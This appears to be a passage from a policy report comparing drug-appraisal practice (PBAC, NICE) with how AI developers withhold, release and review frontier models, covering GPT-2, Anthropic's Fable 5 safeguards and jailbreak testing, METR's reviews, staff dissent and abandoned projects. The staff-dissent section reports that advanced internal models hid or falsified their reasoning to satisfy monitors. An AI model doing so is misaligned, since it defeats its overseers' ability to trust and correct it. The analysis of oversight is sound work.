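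### How often a second attempt succeeds

Sola-Barrado, Wang and McAuslane (2026), in *HTA submission strategies and their associations with rollout times*, followed 95 new drugs on which PBAC made its first decision between 2019 and 2023. PBAC accepted 32 at the first attempt and another 34 after one or more resubmissions. The remaining 29 had no positive recommendation when the researchers stopped collecting data. PBAC therefore later accepted just over half of the 63 drugs it first refused, and it may have accepted more since.

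Companies do better on the early re-entry route. PBS reports show that PBAC recommended 11 of 14 such resubmissions in 2021–22, 8 of 12 in 2022–23 and 11 of 13 in 2023–24, a total of 30 of 39. The high success rate is unsurprising, because PBAC offers this route only when it thinks the problems are easy to fix.

A deal on price or evidence often helps reverse a refusal. Efthymiadou and Kanavos (2022), in *Impact of Managed Entry Agreements on availability of and timely access*, studied 59 refused uses of cancer drugs for which companies had applied again in Australia, England, Scotland or Sweden. Fifty-one succeeded, 45 of them with a managed entry agreement, which can be a simple discount or a deal that links payment to patients' results. Cases with an agreement took an average of 452 days from the original submission to the final decision, compared with 404 days for those without one. The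 study left out companies that gave up after a refusal, so its success rate overstates a typical refused drug's chance of being accepted later.

*Strategic Delay and Bargaining Over Public Insurance Coverage for Drugs in Australia* (Li and Harris, 2026) covers a larger sample of 634 submissions to PBAC for 400 uses of drugs, from 2005 to 2018. Companies reached agreement for 45% of the uses, and the median time to agreement was 16 months. Li and Harris counted an agreement only if PBAC accepted the company's proposed price and patient group, so they treated some conditional approvals as failures. *Analysis of PBAC submissions and outcomes for medicines (2010–2018)* (Lybrand and Wonder, 2020) used a broader definition and found that companies needed an average of 1.70 submissions to get a recommendation.

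Li and Harris also measured what changed between attempts for the same use of a drug. They scored PBAC's confidence in the evidence on a four-point scale, and it rose by 0.42 points by the second attempt and 0.82 by the third. The cost per QALY, which PBAC reports in six bands, fell by about a fifth of a band by the second attempt and half a band by the third, although the first fall could be due to chance. The likelihood that a drug would cost the government more than A$10 million a year did not change consistently. Li and Harris did not compare changes in the patient group.

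A company can change its price very late in the process. In March 2024, PBAC recommended adalimumab for vision-threatening uveitis, an eye disease, after a standard re-entry (PBAC, 2024). It accepted the price the company had offered in its last written reply before the meeting, although it was still uncertain how closely flare-ups of the disease were related to long-term eye damage.

Public attention also seems to matter. Li and Harris found that drugs reached agreement about four months sooner for each standard deviation of extra Google search interest. This doesn't prove that publicity influenced the committee, since people may search more for drugs that meet a serious need. But an AI developer will face similar pressure from customers waiting for a model, so it should record changes in the evidence separately from demand for access.

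### Weak first submissions

A company that can easily reapply may start with a high price or limited evidence and see what the committee says. Li and Harris conclude that delays in Australia partly reflect this kind of bargaining. A company may gain by waiting for better evidence, and it may resist a price cut in Australia because other countries could then demand one too.

The comparison with Canada seems to support this objection. In the study by Sola-Barrado and colleagues, Canada's agency gave a positive first recommendation to 101 of the 134 new drugs, or 75%, compared with 34% in Australia. But the Canadian agency often attaches conditions to a positive recommendation, such as a lower price. Some of the gap may therefore come from drugs that Canada recommends with conditions and Australia rejects unless conditions are met.

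In Australia, however, quick second chances do not seem to have made companies careless. Australia introduced the three faster routes in January 2021. In 2023–24 PBAC accepted 68 of 101 initial submissions, or 67%, compared with a baseline of 48.8% given by PBS (2023). Carelessness should have lowered the rate, but Australia had also been encouraging companies to meet officials before submitting, which may have improved the applications. Most of the successes were also in cases where the company asked for no higher price than existing alternatives. When a company asked for more, PBAC accepted only 12 of 37 initial submissions.

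Repeated attempts are riskier in AI than in health technology appraisal, because a wrong approval can do harm that a discount can't make up for. Suppose a test wrongly passes unsafe filters one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a team that submits an unsafe filter up to five times, with only trivial changes after each failure, has a 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41% chance of passing. A developer should therefore require each new application to explain what has changed since the last one, and record every failed attempt alongside the successful one.

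### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was one of the first well-known refusals to release an AI model, and OpenAI reopened it several times within a year. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but it published the weights of only a 124-million-parameter version. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

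In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters. Before doing so, it had considered how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would build something similar, and whether there was evidence of misuse. It also shared the larger versions with selected researchers who were studying misuse and ways to counter it. On 20 August it published a version with 774 million parameters and a report on the first six months. It published the full model on 5 November.

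By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but other partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two recent graduates had published a replica of the full model in August, so withholding the original achieved less.

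OpenAI met its six-month deadline and explained its reasons as it went. But it did not say in advance what credibility score or detection rate would stop the next release. Each stage also gave only indirect evidence about the next, larger model. OpenAI could not take back the weights if a release proved to be a mistake.

### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reversed its position on Mythos-class models much faster. It launched Claude Fable 5 for all customers on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

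Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but the two new products have different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flag one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, at first only to the partners that already had Mythos Preview. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

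Anthropic referred to its earlier refusal in the launch announcement. It said it had hoped to give all users Mythos-level capabilities once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and that its new safeguards were robust enough. Reliably preventing misuse is a clearer condition than the one in the April system card.

The main reason for the refusal had been that attackers could use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic responded by testing its safeguards in several ways. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers. Separately, Anthropic invited outsiders to break the safeguards, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. An outside partner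 also sent harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Anthropic had also wanted to give defenders a head start. In June it wrote that the model had helped them secure critical software, but it gave no figures for the repairs and did not explain why nine weeks was long enough. A nine-week head start would work about a third of the time under the illustrative rates in Commey's model. The blocks on Fable 5 may have extended the head start, since ordinary customers still couldn't use the model's hacking skills.

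Early versions of Mythos Preview had taken some problematic actions inside Anthropic. The company reported in June that an automated assessment had found a low level of such behaviour in the new model, similar to the level in Opus 4.8. It referred readers to the system card for details and did not discuss the earlier incidents in the announcement.

In its June review, Anthropic also raised a concern that had not been a reason for the refusal. In April it had expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low, but by June it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough. One reason was that Mythos-class models had predicted how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised software had. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It could have missed this problem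 if it had checked only the original reasons. PBAC's limit on new issues is sensible for an applicant seeking a quick decision, but a developer's reviewers should be free to raise any issue.

Anthropic answered its main reason for the refusal in detail but did not go through the others one by one. It could have done so in half a page by listing each April reason with the new evidence and a judgement on whether the reason still applied.

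Anthropic soon changed the new decision again, suspending both models because of the US government's directive and later restoring them. The short notices at the top of the launch announcement record both changes but not the reasons for them. A customer reading only that page would not learn whether Anthropic restored the models because it had fixed a fault or because the government had changed its mind.

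### Why AI records age faster

Hill and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system routinely goes out of date while the system is in use. They give the example of an assistant built into a hospital's patient records. The supplier or the hospital can change the underlying model, the documents it consults, the instructions that shape its answers, its safety controls, or its place in the clinicians' work. Any of these changes can make the system behave differently, even if its name and stated version remain the same, so NICE might have approved a system that no hospital still uses.

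Evidence about drugs also goes out of date, because the comparator changes as doctors adopt new treatments. Some AI tools are nearly as stable as drugs. An example is a locally installed tool that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, answers only yes or no, and is rarely updated. Hill and colleagues don't count such tools as frontier AI, a term they reserve for systems that keep changing and depend heavily on how people set them up.

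Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use, and list the changes that should always lead to a review. These could include a new group of patients, greater autonomy for the system, or different safety controls. Because nobody can predict every change that will matter, problems in actual use should also lead to a review. They also propose requiring developers to explain in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will test them, an idea the FDA already applies to medical devices. They consider version-specific guidance with listed review triggers moderately feasible for NICE, and the requirement for developers a longer-term goal.

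It is hard to decide how large a change must be to trigger a review. If every small update leads to a full review, suppliers have a reason not to report changes. If hardly any updates lead to one, the guidance soon describes a system that no longer exists.

The record of a decision to withhold a model can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because competitors release similar models and defenders patch their software.

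Approvals also go out of date. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too strict at first and planned to relax them to block fewer harmless requests. The 1,000 hours of testing covered the classifiers as they were before launch. Anthropic needs to test them again each time it relaxes them, or the launch announcement will give customers false confidence.

### Dates, events and test results

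A date is the simplest reopening condition. A developer might promise to review a restriction by 1 March, whatever has happened by then. This prompts a review of restrictions that everybody has forgotten, but NICE's experience shows that organisations skip reviews when they are busy. If the date passes without a review, the restriction should stay in force, because otherwise a missed meeting could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The public record should show that the review is overdue and name the person responsible.

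An event can make a review necessary sooner. Besides the triggers that Commey suggests, an obvious one is a rival's release of an equivalent model. The developer has to define "equivalent" beforehand, for example as any model that scores within five points of its own on a named hacking test and that any customer can use. The rival's release should lead to a review, but the developer shouldn't automatically release its own model, since a second dangerous model can still add to the harm. Other events, such as the theft of a vetted partner's account, should prompt the developer to consider tighter restrictions.

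A test result is the condition for reopening a decision that relates most directly to the reason for withholding the model. If the reason was weak filters, the developer might reopen the decision once they stop 99% of prohibited requests in a 500-hour attack by an outside team. But a developer can tune its filters to a known test without making them much safer. Tests can also become too easy, as Cybench did for Mythos Preview. The outside team should therefore use new attacks each time and keep them secret until the test begins.

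The developer also has to decide who can demand a review. In Australia the refused company can apply again. At an AI developer, the equivalent is the product team, which has strong reasons to ask for a release and few to ask for tighter limits, so the safety team and an outside auditor should also be able to demand a review. Customers and researchers without access should be able to request one if they have new evidence, for example that a free tool already offers the same capability. The developer could reject requests that contain nothing new, as long as it does so in writing.

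The hardest problem to notice is a developer quietly relaxing a condition. It might lower the pass mark, choose an easier test or reinterpret a word. It might also drop the risk from its policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion before it widened access to deep research models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic lowered its standard, because it had set no figure in April. In June, it recalled wanting safeguards that would reliably prevent misuse, then described its goal as making any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could stop them before people used them at scale. This may be a fair interpretation of "reliably", since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak.

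A developer sometimes has good reason to change a condition, for instance if it discovers that a test measures the wrong thing. It should keep the original wording in the record, give the date of the change and the reason for it, and disclose whether it already knew the test result when it made the change. If it did, it should also publish whether the model would have passed under the old condition. Filters that stop 98% of prohibited requests may be good enough even if the developer originally required 99%, but the developer should have to defend the lower threshold openly.

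## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

A developer can publish a full record, with conditions and dates, and still leave out the reason that mattered most. NICE has less opportunity to do this, because it rules on companies' medicines and earns nothing from their sales. A developer collects and judges the evidence on its own model, writes the reasons, and gains or loses money from the result.

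### How health appraisal divides the work

NICE gives these jobs to people with different interests. The company supplies the evidence, an outside group criticises it, and a committee decides. Most committee members work outside NICE, for example as NHS doctors or health economists, and some are lay people. A member who declares a direct financial stake in the medicine normally takes no part. The committee can still make mistakes, but anyone who wanted a refusal for an improper reason would have to get it past several people who don't share that reason.

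The last protection is the appeal. The company can appeal, as can the other organisations that NICE formally consulted, such as patient groups and professional bodies, but members of the public can't. An appellant has to argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence NICE received. The appeal panel's members had no part in the appraisal. They don't hear new evidence or write a new recommendation. If they uphold an appeal, they normally send the case back to the committee.

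In 2006 NICE declined to recommend donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, for people in the mild stage of the disease. The drug's maker, Eisai, had received only a read-only copy of the economic model behind the decision, so it could see the results but couldn't test how they changed under different assumptions. NICE's appeal panel and the High Court both rejected Eisai's complaint about this, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that the process had been unfair. NICE then released a working copy and took comments, but kept the restriction. It recommended the drug for mild disease in 2011, after a new appraisal.

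Eisai won on procedure without immediately getting the result it wanted, which is reasonable. But it is worrying that NICE's own panel saw nothing wrong and a court had to correct the fault. An AI developer that sets up an internal appeal should expect the same weakness. Most outsiders also get less from a developer than Eisai got from NICE, because they can read a model's test scores but can't rerun the tests.

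### Motives that a safety reason can hide

Safety is a more flattering reason for withholding a product than most others. The table lists five other possible motives and the signs of each that a reader might find in the record.

| Motive | Sign in the record |
|---|---|
| Scarce computing capacity | Access widens when new chips arrive, although no safeguard has changed |
| Publicity | Impressive test results, but no failures, no estimate of the benefit lost and no condition for ending the restriction |
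| Government pressure | The stated reason first appears just after contact with officials |
| Legal exposure | The excluded users are where the law is strictest, not where misuse is likeliest |
| Protecting a commercial lead | The excluded users are mostly competitors, or the restriction ends on the day a rival launches |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A rival's launch, for example, does reduce the harm that a restriction prevents. The order of events helps to show whether the stated reason is the real one. The record supports the stated reason if the developer named a rival's release as a reopening condition months earlier, then spent two weeks reviewing the remaining harm. If it lifted the restriction within hours and reviewed nothing, it was probably protecting its lead.

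Readers can only see these signs if the record states who first proposed the restriction and when, how many of the excluded customers the developer had the capacity to serve, and when it discussed the model with officials. Developers seldom publish these facts. The date of the first proposal is especially useful, because a safety concern that staff wrote down before the chips ran short is unlikely to have been invented to hide the shortage.

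Developers often have more than one motive for restricting a model. Claude Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about dangerous biology, but also for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Blocking the copying protects Anthropic's business, whether or not it also improves safety. A developer could acknowledge all its motives in the record and state whether it would still withhold the model if it had twice as many chips and no competitors.

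Other motives can lead developers to deploy a model they would otherwise hold back, and these are probably stronger, since most developers earn more by releasing a model than by withholding it.

- **Revenue from waiting customers.** The developer lowers the pass mark after it has seen the test result.
- **Fear of falling behind.** The record discusses rivals' models at length and the possible harm briefly.
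- **Investors.** The safety review keeps moving until after a share sale or a results announcement.
- **Dependence on the model internally.** The developer restricts customers but never reviews its own staff's use.
- **Embarrassment.** Withholding the new model would mean admitting that a similar one already on sale is unsafe, so the record never compares the two.

If one of these motives prevents a refusal altogether, there is no decision record to inspect. A developer can partly fix this by logging every written proposal to withhold a model and, if the proposal was rejected, the name of the person who rejected it.

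### Is withholding a form of marketing?

Since at least 2019, critics have accused developers of promoting their models by calling them dangerous. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. It published the full model nine months later, after the decision had already brought it publicity.

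The usual reply to doubts about a developer's stated reasons is that withholding a capability costs money. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, listed nine things that made it hard to tell what kind of company Anthropic was. They included a large effort to speed up AI research and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered by listing decisions, including the delay of Mythos, that he said had helped safety at great commercial cost. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the exchange and accepts that the costs were substantial. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the decisions were sinister schemes, but he suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, left Anthropic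 little choice.

The cost of restricting a model is good evidence that the stated reasons are sincere only if the developer really paid it. A company that lacks the chips to serve a million customers loses little by restricting a model to a few dozen partners. The separate entry for lost revenue in a justification would let readers roughly check this.

A developer accused of marketing can benefit from the publicity and still be right about the danger, because the ability to break into operating systems makes a model both impressive and frightening. To show that the danger is exaggerated, a critic needs evidence about the model, and someone outside the company needs access to the model to gather it.

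### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had more access of this kind than most outsiders. Its reviews of Anthropic mainly test the company's claims that risks are low, but reviewers could examine a company's reasons for withholding a model in the same way.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers used only the internal version of the August risk report, the one that disclosed "Model 2", and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its comments but changed none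 of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and some of these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

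Even when a conclusion is right, a wrong argument for it can lead to bad decisions later. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable model with the same safeguards may be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, that reason no longer holds after the next big improvement. A decision not to release a model can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer blames weak filters when the greater danger is that someone could steal the model. It will improve the filters, meet its own condition for reopening the decision, and release the model with the greater danger still there.

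In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on a section of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

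By November METR had much better access but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. It may have been concerned about safety, since faster rivals might be more dangerous, or about protecting its lead, and readers can't tell which mattered more. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

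In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The most revealing discrepancy was in how the public and private reports described the speed-up from AI. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have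 been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate, but omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Only someone who had read both versions could notice this, just as only the FDA could compare its refusal letters with the companies' press releases. Outside reviewers of a non-deployment decision should therefore be explicitly asked to compare the public summary with the confidential version, sentence by sentence.

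### Staff who disagree

A company's staff may know that a stated reason is incomplete, and they may disagree with the decision itself. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

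Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

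The account's sources were anonymous, not all of them worked at the two companies, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Two dozen such sources can't establish what most of the staff think. But neither company denied in its quoted reply that the debate was happening, and an outsider could not have learned about it from the published records of their restrictions.

Anthropic announced its pause on general releases six days later, and a suspicious reader might conclude that the article forced the decision. The training delay, at least, was not a response to publication, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned delays to pretraining when answering Mills. Amodei did not say when the release pause began, and a starting date would probably have shown whether the article prompted it.

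Medicine has an example of dissent in a published file, though it concerns an approval. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, overruled the reviewers. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed to the commissioner, who let the decision stand. Woodcock's official reason was that a small rise in a muscle protein was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. According to papers the FDA released, she had also raised the manufacturer's need for capital in internal discussions. This doesn't prove that money decided the case, but without the dissent the public would probably not have known that anyone had mentioned the company's finances.

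An AI developer should let any employee who worked on the model or its tests submit a signed or anonymous objection before the decision. The decision-maker then replies in writing, and neither edits the other's text. Employees who wanted a release need the same right as those who wanted a tighter restriction. The public summary can give the number of objections on each side and their main grounds, and the full texts can go in the confidential version. The summary should also give the size of the group the objections came from, because three objections mean more from a safety team of ten than from a company of several thousand.

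Staff also need protection if they object. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Ordinary disagreement about a release may not qualify, so a developer would have to extend the channel to cover it voluntarily. Even then, anonymity is weak in a small team where everyone knows each other's opinions. An outside reviewer could interview staff separately and report the disagreements without names.

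### Three remedies compared

| Remedy | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal officer separate from the product team | Low: a small team, and perhaps a few days' delay | Weak: the company pays the officer and can replace them |
| Outside reviewers with access | Moderate: expert staff, secure equipment and weeks of work | Depends on who pays, who controls redactions and who can end the access |
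| Public appeal route | High: a standing panel, legal advice and longer delays | Strong, if the developer doesn't choose the panel |

A developer could have an internal officer, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, certify the reasons for every restriction. An internal officer can see everything and act the same day. The officer should report to the board, because an officer who reports to the chief executive will struggle to contradict a reason the chief executive has announced. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an even easier check, a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That may catch errors, but it adds no independence, because Claude is Anthropic's own product and belongs to the family of models under assessment.

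Outside reviewers can compare what a company says with what it knows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can still require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

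Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

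Gyges is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and has twice called the company's evidence inadequate. This criticism is a useful check on the company's claims. A developer could strengthen this check by signing a fixed-term contract that it can't end after a bad review, and by letting a third party settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

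Somebody also needs to check the reviewers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own view and spot evaluators who are too friendly to companies. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the science is too young for simple auditing, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Reasons for refusing to deploy can be too vague as well. A reviewer can check the claim that filters stop fewer than 99% of prohibited requests, but not the claim that they are "not yet at the standard".

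A public appeal is the only one of the three that the people affected can start themselves. A panel for AI could use NICE's grounds for appeal and hear complaints that a developer ignored its own procedure or reached a conclusion its evidence couldn't support. Like NICE's panel, it should send a faulty decision back instead of replacing it, so that a procedural mistake never leads directly to the release of a dangerous model. Organisations that think a restriction is too loose should also be able to appeal. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the panel would have to hear those appeals before publication.

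Customers who want access would use the appeal route heavily, and competitors might use it to learn secrets. NICE limits the number of appeals by accepting them only from organisations that took part in the appraisal, and an AI panel could require appellants to have commented on the draft. The panel would also need members who are allowed to read the sealed annex. One developer would rarely have enough cases to justify a standing panel, so several could share one, with a fixed budget that no single company can cut.

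The internal officer is enough for a restriction lasting a few weeks. Outside reviewers are worth adding when the restriction lasts for months, when the main evidence is secret, or when staff have objected in writing. An appeal is useful only if the developer has published reasons that somebody can challenge. Anthropic's one sentence on "Model 2" gives an appellant nothing to challenge, so the panel should also accept a complaint that the developer gave no reason.

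## When hospitals, public bodies and companies decline or stop using an AI system

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but many hospitals, schools, councils and businesses decide whether to buy an AI system or build a small one, so most refusals probably happen in these organisations. Outsiders hear about very few of them. A hospital that turns down a supplier has no system card to publish and no customers waiting for an explanation, and its managers may simply let a trial lapse.

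### Why organisations drop AI systems

Chappidi and Singh started their study of these decisions by reviewing 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons they found into six groups. Ethical concerns include discrimination and invasion of privacy. Stakeholder feedback covers cases where protests or consultation led to the decision, whatever the complaint was about. Development problems include missing data and poor model performance. The other groups are limited resources, legal concerns and organisational dynamics, such as a change of priorities or a lack of support from senior managers.

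They then looked for these reasons in real cases. They searched the incident database's field describing each organisation's response for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52, mostly because the organisation had not really abandoned the system or the case did not involve an AI system. The table compares the remaining 91 with the 17 cases from their survey of practitioners. A case can count in several rows.

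| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 9 |

Some of the database figures are uncertain, since the paper gives 3 cases of organisational dynamics in one place and 10 in another. In five of the survey cases, the organisation kept a system that the respondent thought it should have dropped.

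The survey is small and the database covers public failures, so neither column shows how common each reason is. The difference between them makes sense, though, because news reports about biased algorithms seldom mention budgets, and a project abandoned before launch has harmed nobody outside the organisation.

If an organisation's form for recording these decisions had only one box for the reason, headed "risk", staff would have to leave it empty or write something untrue in 14 of the 17 survey cases, because the respondent reported no ethical concern. For example, they might write "too risky" for a project that ran out of money.

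A box for "cost" alone would be no better. If an organisation records only that a tool was too expensive, it may buy the tool once the price falls, without noticing that no one checked it for bias. All three survey cases that involved ethical concerns had other reasons too. In one, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, the respondent also reported organisational, development and resource problems, and fixing those problems would not have made the chatbot safe for applicants.

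Organisations may also prefer to give the least embarrassing reason. Critics had accused Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, of producing misinformation. When Stanford abandoned it, according to Chappidi and Singh, a spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Both cost and misinformation may have been reasons for the decision.

Chappidi and Singh suggest appealing to managers' concern about costs. For example, someone worried about privacy could point out how much a regulator's investigation would cost. That may well stop a bad project, but the record should still include the privacy problem, because the cost argument may no longer hold if the budget changes.

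### Projects that come back

Many of the survey respondents expected their organisation to return to the abandoned system. One would return given "better employee bandwidth", another given "more time", and a third if it could work closely with front-line organisations. These are loosely reopening conditions, but "more time" is too vague for anyone to tell when it has been met. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for revisiting an abandoned system and keep them up to date.

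Three respondents reported that outsourcing their projects was cheaper or easier. One project was an in-house language model, and another was a tool that summarised notifications for software engineers. An organisation that stops building a tool and buys a similar one has rejected only in-house development. Recording the project as "abandoned" would mislead anyone worried about the tool's effects.

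Some projects could have ended earlier. Four respondents had trouble obtaining ground truth, the correct answers needed to train and check a model, and two of them still went on to the modelling stage. In another case, a respondent warned that a tool for extracting details from leases would produce made-up details, but the client wanted AI and the project went ahead. If the tool fails, a dated note of the warning will be more useful than anyone's memory of it.

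Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined how organisations come to abandon a system because of the harm it does or could do. They analysed 40 cases and found that campaigns against an algorithm tend to go through six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Roughly, people find out about the system, work out what is wrong with it, spread the word and argue with its owner, who then decides to abandon it and shuts it down. Campaigns may repeat some phases. The outcome also depends on the technology and on the people and institutions around it.

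A public campaign produces reports, letters and news stories, so researchers can reconstruct the organisation's reasons for its decision even if it never publishes them. When a company quietly drops a project, outsiders may never find out about it or publicise it, and the company's own note of the decision may be the only evidence.

An AI system's "death" is not always permanent. Johnson and colleagues call a system that returns "reincarnated", and Chappidi and Singh found several examples while checking the database. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Recording where and when a suspension applied would make both cases easy to follow.

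### How NICE has judged AI products

Hospitals in England can get help with these decisions from NICE, which now appraises AI products as well as drugs. It mostly appraises AI products in its HealthTech programme for devices, tests and software, often through a quick early assessment of products that have little evidence yet.

The results of NICE's evaluations look very different depending on who counts them. *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*, by five NICE researchers (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues), found 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026, covering 236 products. Of the 27 that NICE had published, 23 (85%) allowed early or routine use of at least some of the products. A year earlier, *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Leonard, Warttig and Gildea, had found 16 guidance documents on products that use AI, 10 of which restricted AI to research.

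This is partly because Harmala and colleagues included apps and websites that may not use AI. They also counted an evaluation as favourable if NICE allowed even one of the products in it, much as NICE's success rate for drugs includes "optimised" recommendations. About a third of the 16 documents that Leonard and colleagues included were guidance still in development, so some of the restrictions may have been provisional.

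Neither count separates routine use from use while more evidence is collected. NICE's web page on its AI guidance lists titles and dates but not recommendations, so anyone who wants to know how many AI products NICE has turned down has to open every document.

Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI* reports that NICE let the NHS use four AI tools that help detect fractures on X-rays during two years of evidence collection, provided that the medical devices regulator approved them. NICE did not recommend software for finding and measuring lung nodules on CT scans, because there was too little evidence. Harmala and colleagues found that the most common essential gap, in 15 evaluations, was evidence of effectiveness. Either nobody had compared the product with standard care, or the studies had been too short.

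### CaRi-Heart, from research to routine use

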